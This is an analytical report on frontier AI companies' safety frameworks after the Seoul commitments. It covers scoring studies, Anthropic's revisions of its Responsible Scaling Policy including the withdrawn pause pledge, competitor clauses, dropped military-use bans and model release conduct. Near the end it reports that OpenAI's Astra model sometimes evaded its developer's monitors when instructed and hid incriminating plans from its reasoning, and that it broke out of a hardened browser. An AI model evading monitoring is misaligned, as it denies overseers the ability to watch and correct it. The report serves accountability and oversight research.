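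All three Chinese signatories are among the companies that published nothing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign at Seoul, although the pledge's creators had approached others. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate set of domestic commitments that 17 Chinese firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024. Those firms promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards.

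The Chinese signatories also have a local template for the missing framework. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework for other developers to adopt. Its "yellow lines" give early warning of a danger, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. A model that crosses a red line may face limits on its further development or release. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such frameworks compulsory.

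Mistral has not published a framework, but it may have written one. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Supplying a framework only to that office would not keep the Seoul promise, which was to publish one.

Little had changed by the middle of 2026. Stelling and colleagues revised their study after February 2026 and still listed the same six companies as having published no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, confirmed this for Mistral and Z.ai. For IBM and Samsung, the most recent evidence is METR's December 2025 count.

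The known changes in 2026 are revisions by companies that already had a framework. Meta had a second version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, by June. Anthropic published four new versions of its RSP between February and May, and METR's *Published company policies* also lists a later one, version 3.4. The gap between companies that published a framework and those that did not has therefore widened, at least in the amount of text.

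### What the frameworks oblige companies to do

A company can publish a framework that leaves it free to do almost anything. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, read all twelve frameworks to find out what they require. They drew up 65 criteria from the way industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance manage risk, and gave each a weight according to its importance. The criteria cover four dimensions, which count equally:

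- Risk identification is about how a company looks for dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk the company will accept and what measurements would show that a model is near the limit.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the checks that they work.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion, for a total of 780 scores. They gave a reason for each score and included the relevant wording where the framework had any. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

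Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18, xAI and Nvidia 16, Magic 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8. The median was 18 percent.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
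| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

These scores measure companies against a standard that Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational, not how well they kept the pledge. Nobody at Seoul promised to manage risk as a nuclear operator does.

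The last column is more useful because it compares the companies with one another. The researchers combined the highest scores that any company earned on each criterion. A company that copied all of these practices would score 54 percent, three times the median. Some of the practices come from companies that few people consider leaders in AI safety. G42 promises yearly external audits of its compliance with its framework. Naver, a South Korean internet company, tests its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold, and Nvidia promises regular safety drills. While xAI states only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", Amazon describes its security over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards.

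I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 54, however.

The combined best-practice score takes the highest of up to twelve judgements on each criterion, so it also includes the scorers' most generous judgements. Sixteen of the 65 best practices come from outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company far from the frontier may promise more because it faces less pressure to deliver. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether they scored it too generously.

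The detailed scores are better evidence about the Seoul pledge because several criteria match what the signatories promised. One is that outsiders should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for quantitative thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". One of OpenAI's thresholds is more precise. A model crosses it if it can produce a generation's worth of improvement in AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months.

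The signatories had also agreed to take outside advice on their thresholds. Almost every company scored zero for seeking advice on how much risk to accept, and Google DeepMind got the highest score, 10 percent, for mentioning relevant research and industry forums. Companies may have consulted their governments privately without saying so in their frameworks.

No framework scored above 50 percent on the promise to stop. OpenAI committed to halting development at its highest thresholds but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Executives make the final decision at most companies. OpenAI's leadership can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, and at Anthropic the decision rests with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy.

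Outside checks are scarce too. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored zero on whether they had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Such a promise would carry little risk for a company unless it expected unfavorable findings.

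Stelling and colleagues examined xAI's and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework revisions and found that both weakened some commitments without a clear justification, although the Seoul signatories had agreed to publish their reasons for any change. xAI had promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In its August version, xAI dropped the testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, and replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also removed the names of the three councils that oversaw its framework.

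Under the five verdicts, these weaker passages come close to promises dropped without notice. The new documents were public, but a reader would have had to compare the versions line by line to notice what was missing. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it removed a pause pledge from its policy in February 2026. The scores are based on Anthropic's May 2025 version, so they do not reflect that change.

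Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for companies' own planning than for holding companies to account. This seems right for most of the twelve. A framework can help engineers decide what to test even if an outsider could never prove a breach from its wording.

### Grades for whole companies

SaferAI scored only the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers a company's safety record more broadly, using 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, harms that have already occurred, and governance. Its nine companies are seven Seoul signatories and two that never signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

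The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and press reports, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven outside experts graded the companies on the domains they knew best, and each could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0. The results below appear beside the overall scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

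| Company | Seoul framework in June 2026 | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade | Score in 2026 | Score in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published, substantially implemented | B- | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | C+ | C | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | Published, implementation in progress | C | C | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Meta | Published, substantially implemented | C- | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 |
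| Z.ai | Not published | D- | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| xAI | Published, implementation in progress | D | F | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Mistral | Not published | F | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, and the institute gives the company a C in its table but a C+ in its text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C. xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point, which is too large a drop to dismiss. Some of the movement may still come from changes to the index, which gained two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions.

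Companies that signed at Seoul but did not publish a framework received almost no credit for signing. Z.ai, which signed, got the same framework grade as Alibaba Cloud, which did not. Mistral, another signatory, got the same grade as DeepSeek, which also had not signed. Reviewers gave a little credit for signing safety commitments, though one dismissed such commitments as "generic". They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause pledges.

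The second column of the table needs caution because it relies partly on the companies' own survey answers, which the institute acknowledges it cannot verify. "Substantially implemented" means that most of the safeguards in a framework are in operation. The institute's November 2025 review of the Seoul pledge also rated xAI "substantially implemented", based on its survey response. xAI did not return the 2026 survey, and its status fell to "in progress". The drop may reflect a change in xAI's safeguards or only the missing survey response.

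In its survey answers, OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Such admissions are more credible than claims of success, because a company has little reason to invent an unflattering answer.

The institute also campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral observer. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The outside reviewers limit this bias but do not remove it, because the institute chose the reviewers and the indicators, and it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

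The index does not independently confirm SaferAI's results either, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks, although its own reviewers did the grading. The two assessments rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead because its framework was more explicit about how a disaster might unfold, while the index's reviewers preferred Google DeepMind's. Both assessments found that Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest frameworks, and that even these leave a great deal to the companies' discretion.

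Mistral, which came last, objects to how the index treats open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. The objection is fair for at least one of the 37 indicators, which rewards companies for preventing users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company that releases its weights can do little to stop this. But Mistral failed five of the six domains, so a better result on that indicator would hardly have improved its overall result, and releasing weights does not prevent a company from publishing a safety framework.

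## How AI companies rewrote their pledges on pausing and on military use

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023 and keeps the old ones online, so anyone can trace how its pause pledge changed. The pledge began with one narrow exception, which Anthropic widened in 2024 before withdrawing the pledge in February 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also loosened their terms for stopping. OpenAI and Google have withdrawn bans on military uses of AI too, and explained those changes much less fully.

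### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. If a test showed warning signs and the next level of safeguards was not ready, the company would pause training and study the risk. It would not resume training a model close to the next level until it had defined that level and put the security measures in place. If a model had already passed the threshold, staff would immediately lock down access to its weights and executives would consider deleting them.

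Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause, and to keep existing models available to its partners during one. It told the British government that the pause pledge was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

In a footnote, Anthropic also rejected the excuse that one more dangerous model would matter little if competitors had already released their own. It wrote that the danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose the same danger.

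Anthropic's pledge allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules and publish its reasons as far as possible. A rival company with mediocre safeguards would not have come close to being such an emergency.

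### The wider exception of 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024 and kept the main promise. In its opening, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But the new version broadened the exception, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. The table compares the 2023 exception with the competitor clause as worded in version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

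| | Emergency exception, 2023 | Competitor clause, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it off | A "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state | Any frontier developer |
| What they do | Scale so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | Pass a threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world |
| Why Anthropic may relax its rules | AI could help with the defence | Anthropic would add little to the total risk |
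| Duty towards governments | Consult them first | Press the US government to regulate |
| Duty towards the public | Publish the reasons as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own |

Anthropic had thus adopted the argument it rejected a year earlier. Readers could easily have missed this, because the competitor clause is not among the eleven changes that the company listed as the most notable in its change log for version 2.0.

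Anthropic also dropped its financial promise. By version 2.2, it promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses, and it did not record the removal of the earlier wording in any of its logs. Of the five verdicts, "dropped without notice" fits best. The promise mattered because it required the company to prepare before any danger appeared, when it could still arrange its spending and contracts around a possible pause.

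Version 2.2 also gave Anthropic more ways to avoid a pause. If a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. These could include blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. The company would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights only if such measures failed, which it expected to be rare. It still promised that, while a model lacked its required security, it would pause training on any new model that was at least as capable.

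When it published version 2.0, Anthropic also reported four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It finished one round of tests three days late. It changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an update. Some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain were not designed to provide the safety margin that the policy required.

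Anthropic's disclosure of the three-day delay was unusually candid, since outsiders would probably never have learned about it otherwise. The remedies are less reassuring, because Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed safety margin with informal estimates. It gave reasons for both changes, including that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. Still, a company that writes its own rules can respond to a missed requirement by relaxing it, as Anthropic did with both of these.

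### Two edits in the spring of 2025

Anthropic's 2023 models needed AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). The company had promised to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model, so that it would always know what to look for next. It dropped this promise in version 2.1 of its policy, on 31 March 2025, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The log in the policy document records both promises, but the summary on Anthropic's website mentions only the new one.

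Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. It narrowed the list of people from whom Anthropic had to protect a model's weights. The policy had previously made an explicit exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state.

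Anthropic defined a "sophisticated insider" by access rather than skill, as anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The ASL-3 standard did not cover theft by these insiders, so the only employees it covered were those who had no ordinary way to reach the weights.

Anthropic argued that the extra protection was unnecessary at this level. Its main fear was that a model would help large numbers of people with little training to make biological or chemical weapons. It thought these people were more likely to get that help through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through stolen weights. Only a few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is a reasonable judgement about probabilities, but a thief who posted the weights online would also give many people a model without safeguards.

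The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before announcing that it had met the standard. Outsiders can't tell whether the security team had noticed a requirement that made little sense or could not meet the requirement in time. The company called the revision minor, but it made the change openly, explaining it in its log and publishing a marked-up copy.

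### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and removed the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the entire industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

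| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Required if safeguards fell behind, subject to the competitor clause | Required in two defined situations |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by states | Required at the highest threshold for AI research | Recommended to the industry |
| Models that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | Required a written case that the company had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No longer a threshold |
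| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Yearly outside check that the company followed its procedures | Required | Kept |
| Regular reports on overall risk | Not required | Required every three to six months |
| Public list of safety goals | Not required | Required, but the goals are not binding |

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the average 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it promises to delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it promises to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

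Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic fears this situation most, and it is also where a pause would hurt the company most. Gaps in its knowledge also favour going ahead over pausing, because both promises depend on evidence about rivals, and the company admits it will often lack enough information to know whether they apply.

Anthropic also promised to make a "significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more to adopt, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

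The new Risk Reports are meant to restore some of the lost pressure by making Anthropic publish its reasoning. In each report, the company has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. If it thinks the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies proceeding partly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must also compare its safeguards with theirs and say what it has done to promote regulation. If that argument is a major factor in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Under the competitor clause, Anthropic could have relaxed its safeguards without publishing any such analysis.

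Outside reviewers of these reports must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone there, and they may publish criticism of the company. But the policy requires a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic said its current models did not yet require a review, though it had begun trial reviews.

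Anthropic has made some progress on the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it sets these goals and decides whether it has met them. By April 2026 it had launched its planned research projects on ambitious new forms of security and finished an internal report on data retention. In October it completed a third goal almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). That goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the outsiders in its bug bounty programme.

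### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

The later changes were smaller, and some strengthened oversight. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lists them all in its log.

After readers asked about pausing, Anthropic added a passage on the subject in version 3.1 of its policy, on 2 April. The company called this a clarification and explained that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. In the policy, it now says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment applies. The passage describes the company's attitude but adds no obligation, since a company is always free to stop its own work.

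Version 3.2, on 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. This is probably the most useful of the later changes. Until then, Anthropic had to arrange an outside review only in the narrow circumstances described above, and it chose the reviewers itself after consulting the trust.

Anthropic revised its policy's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in version 3.3, on 26 May. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose, at least in general terms, whenever it removes a passage from a public Risk Report, which its previous report had already done. It also no longer requires that all staff with regular clearance see the full text. Anthropic now promises to share it with at least 200 people and to give the rest a lightly redacted copy. The company said some information had become too sensitive to share across a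 growing company. The policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, so the change somewhat weakens an internal check.

Anthropic has had the most trouble defining the threshold for automated AI research. It replaced the definition in version 3.0, clarified it in 3.1 and revised it again in 3.4. Under the latest wording, a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which steady progress would not indicate. A model that stays below the threshold does not trigger either of the remaining promises to delay, or the automatic outside review.

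### Anthropic's reasons

The main argument for version 3.0 is about competition, because the danger to the world depends on every company that builds powerful models. If the most careful developer stops and the others continue, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

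Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. The company switched on the safeguards as a precaution, but the evidence was too uncertain to persuade other companies or governments to act.

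The stricter levels might also have been impossible for one company to reach. The highest security level that RAND, a research organisation, has defined for AI companies is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. According to Anthropic, RAND considers this level "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

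Williams and Freund also report the argument that managers have a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if crossing it obliges the company to buy very expensive safeguards or stop work. Outsiders may then underestimate the risk.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and so had not crossed the threshold that required a written safety case. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on subjective judgements. Fourteen days later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed the threshold. Anthropic had meanwhile published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its most capable models, so it did not entirely avoid the work of a safety case. But a critic could reasonably say that the company removed the threshold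 just as its models were about to cross it.

### The case against the change

The simplest objection is that a pledge means little if a company can drop it once it becomes hard to keep. Companies don't need a pledge to take precautions that are easy or good for business. The pause pledge was valuable because it applied when stopping would hurt the company's business, and competition is the main reason it would. Anthropic knew about competition in 2023, when it wrote that its rivals' dangerous models would not excuse its own.

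Anthropic also assumes that a pause would change nothing except who was in the lead. Williams and Freund disagree, arguing that a pause by a leading developer would have credibly signaled that the risks were serious and might have prompted others to work together to solve the problem of competition. They do not expect a Risk Report to have the same effect, even one in which Anthropic admits that the danger is unacceptably high. The pledge had also put the company's reputation at stake, since breaking it would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators.

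Critics also worry that other companies will copy the retreat. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this worry, because its strategy, which its chief executive calls a "race to the top", depends on other companies copying it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. Those companies, he writes, then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If Anthropic's example has that much influence, it can also make a weaker policy respectable.

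Some critics felt misled as well. Williams and Freund note that many people had taken the pause pledge to be binding, despite the competitor clause, and that Anthropic did not correct them. Anthropic needs public trust because its new commitments depend largely on its own reports, and the change reduced that trust.

The two researchers nevertheless came to view version 3.0 fairly favourably. They disliked it at first, mostly because it dropped the pledge to pause, and they still think this makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would ever pause. They thought it could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the competitor clause when the time came, or openly replaced it with something else. They preferred the last option because relying on the clause would have tempted the company to understate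 how much its own models added to the danger.

They also valued the Risk Reports, particularly because these cover models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on unreleased models. Their main reservation was that the company would still be "grading its own homework". They suggested further commitments it could have made without waiting for its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

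Williams and Freund's assessment seems fair as a comparison of Anthropic's options in 2026, but it is less reassuring about pledges in general. Their argument about honesty is strong only if the company was never likely to pause, and in that case the pledge had given the public false assurance for more than two years.

They also thought that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believed that companies could only slow down together. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. In his November essay, Amodei called for laws that would limit the speed of AI development and require outside evaluators to work inside the companies, though he still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". No pledge required Anthropic to pause, but Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that by the end of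 November it had paused the general release of new advanced models.

### Revision or breach?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the pledge had been conditional since 2024, because the competitor clause let the company lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund say this made all its commitments conditional in principle. On this view, version 3.0 only moved a condition from a footnote to the main text.

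The clause cannot justify the withdrawal of the pledge, because it allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards only after a specific event, and the company did not claim that the event had occurred. Until then, Anthropic owed the public a high level of protection. Version 3.0 reversed that default, so the company now has to adopt the stronger measures only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors adopt them too.

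Anthropic relied instead on its right to amend the policy, which it had reserved from the beginning, subject to board approval and consultation with the trust. In 2023, however, it had told readers to expect mostly incremental updates. It withdrew the pledge before any model had required it to pause, so nobody can point to a time when it should have paused under the old policy and didn't. The pledge is best classed as "openly revised", although the revision removed its most important part.

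The announcement of version 3.0 discusses the policy's failures frankly and at length but never uses the word "pause". Readers had to infer that the company had withdrawn its commitment to pause from the statement that it was separating its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, or learn of it elsewhere. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, was more direct in a separate post quoted by Williams and Freund, where he called the move away from implied commitments to pause "the biggest change of RSP v3".

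### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under the first framework OpenAI adopted, in December 2023, it would release a model only if the risk that remained after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. The company made no exception for competition. In a new version published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

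OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2024 clause had no such minimum. OpenAI's clause is therefore better on paper, although the company itself decides whether it has met the conditions. OpenAI also mentioned the clause in its announcement, while Anthropic had put its own in a footnote.

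Google DeepMind softened its language in February 2025. In its first framework, published in May 2024, the company wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put release or development on hold, or introduce further protocols. In the new version, its response "may involve" a hold. The company also presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them. A year later, Anthropic similarly distinguished between what it recommended for the industry and what it would do itself.

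Meta's February 2025 framework required the company to stop development if a model posed a "critical" risk that it could not reduce. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If people could already get the same help elsewhere, perhaps from a competitor's model, Meta might not have to stop. The threshold therefore included a comparison with rivals, and Meta needed no separate competitor clause. Meta has since replaced this framework.

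Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found that all four companies had, in Axios's words, "weakened or eliminated" their earlier commitments to pause. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The changes differed considerably between companies. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause. OpenAI added an exception but, as Stelling and colleagues found, still promised to halt development at its highest thresholds. Google DeepMind kept the possibility of a hold but made it less definite.

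The dates partly support the fear of imitation. Anthropic introduced its broad competitor clause in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added conditions about competitors within six months. But all three faced the same competition and might have reached the same conclusion independently. Version 3.0 cannot have prompted the changes at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, since it appeared about a year after them.

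### The bans on military use

OpenAI and Google once had prohibitions that did not depend on thresholds or tests. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. That day the company replaced the policies with a shorter text that omitted the phrase. OpenAI still prohibited customers from using its services to harm people or to develop or use weapons.

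OpenAI presented the new text as clearer and more readable, and did not announce that it had lifted the ban on military use. The Intercept reported the deletion two days later. OpenAI defended the change only after a journalist asked about it, saying that some national security work fitted its mission and citing its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to protect open-source software. This was a reasonable argument for a narrower ban, since the old wording could have excluded purely defensive work.

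Google published its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. It promised instead to use human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

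Google announced that it had updated its principles. In a blog post the same day, two executives wrote that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments that shared their values should work together. They did not mention that the list was gone. Journalists noticed by comparing the new page with the old one, and their reports focused mainly on the missing promise on weapons.

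Both companies replaced a rule that outsiders could apply with a standard that requires judgement. A contract to build a weapon would plainly have broken the promise in Google's old list, but under the new principles the company could argue that the weapon was lawful and that it had exercised proper oversight. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that much had changed since companies broadly prohibited military work, citing efforts by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others to work with the armed forces.

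| Change | Date | What the company told readers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lifts its ban on military use | January 2024 | That the new policies were clearer; nothing about the ban |
| Anthropic adds a broad competitor clause | October 2024 | The clause was in a footnote, but not in the log of changes |
| Google drops its list of forbidden applications | February 2025 | That it had new principles; nothing about the list |
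| OpenAI adds a competitor clause | April 2025 | The clause and its conditions, in the announcement |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard | May 2025 | The change and the reasons, in the log |
| Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge | February 2026 | The reasons at length, without using the word "pause" |

None of these companies hid the new text, but readers had a harder time finding out what the old text had said. Both military bans were short enough for a journalist to spot the change quickly, but readers need a marked-up copy to compare versions of a twenty-page safety framework. Anthropic's website lists marked-up copies for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 2.0, which widened the exception, or version 3.0, which withdrew the pledge.

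## What companies did when new models were ready for release

Each new model lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with the rules it had published by then. Several companies published safety reports late or not at all. But Anthropic and OpenAI switched on stronger safeguards because their frameworks called for them, and in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models. OpenAI's documents show that it stopped both times more because of security incidents than because of thresholds.

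### From the first test to the system card

Safety frameworks differ in detail, but most prescribe the same sequence. A company tests a model for dangerous abilities, compares the results with its thresholds, applies the required safeguards, decides whether to release the model, and reports what it found. The report is usually a system card (some companies call it a model card), which describes the model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

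OpenAI completed this sequence in about four weeks with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

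In later tests, Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it assembled 20 more recent flaws. While working on these, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. It also broke out of a hardened browser in expert-led tests. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

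OpenAI had meanwhile isolated Astra more strictly, extended its monitoring and trained the model to refuse more requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged this sufficient for release. The company's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body. In July, the Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to remove that power.

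OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and published a system card the same day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told the model to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. OpenAI thus reported on time and included bad news, but it made every judgement in the process itself.

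### Late and missing safety reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available free to everyone on 25 March 2025, without a model card. The company said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which implies that it was a frontier model. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics argued Google had broken its promises to the White House and at the Seoul summit.

Google explained that it considered the release "experimental". It published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the model became public, when it relabelled essentially the same model a "preview". The card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added that third parties had tested the model, but did not name them. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, sets out these dates. Google published a longer technical report in late June.

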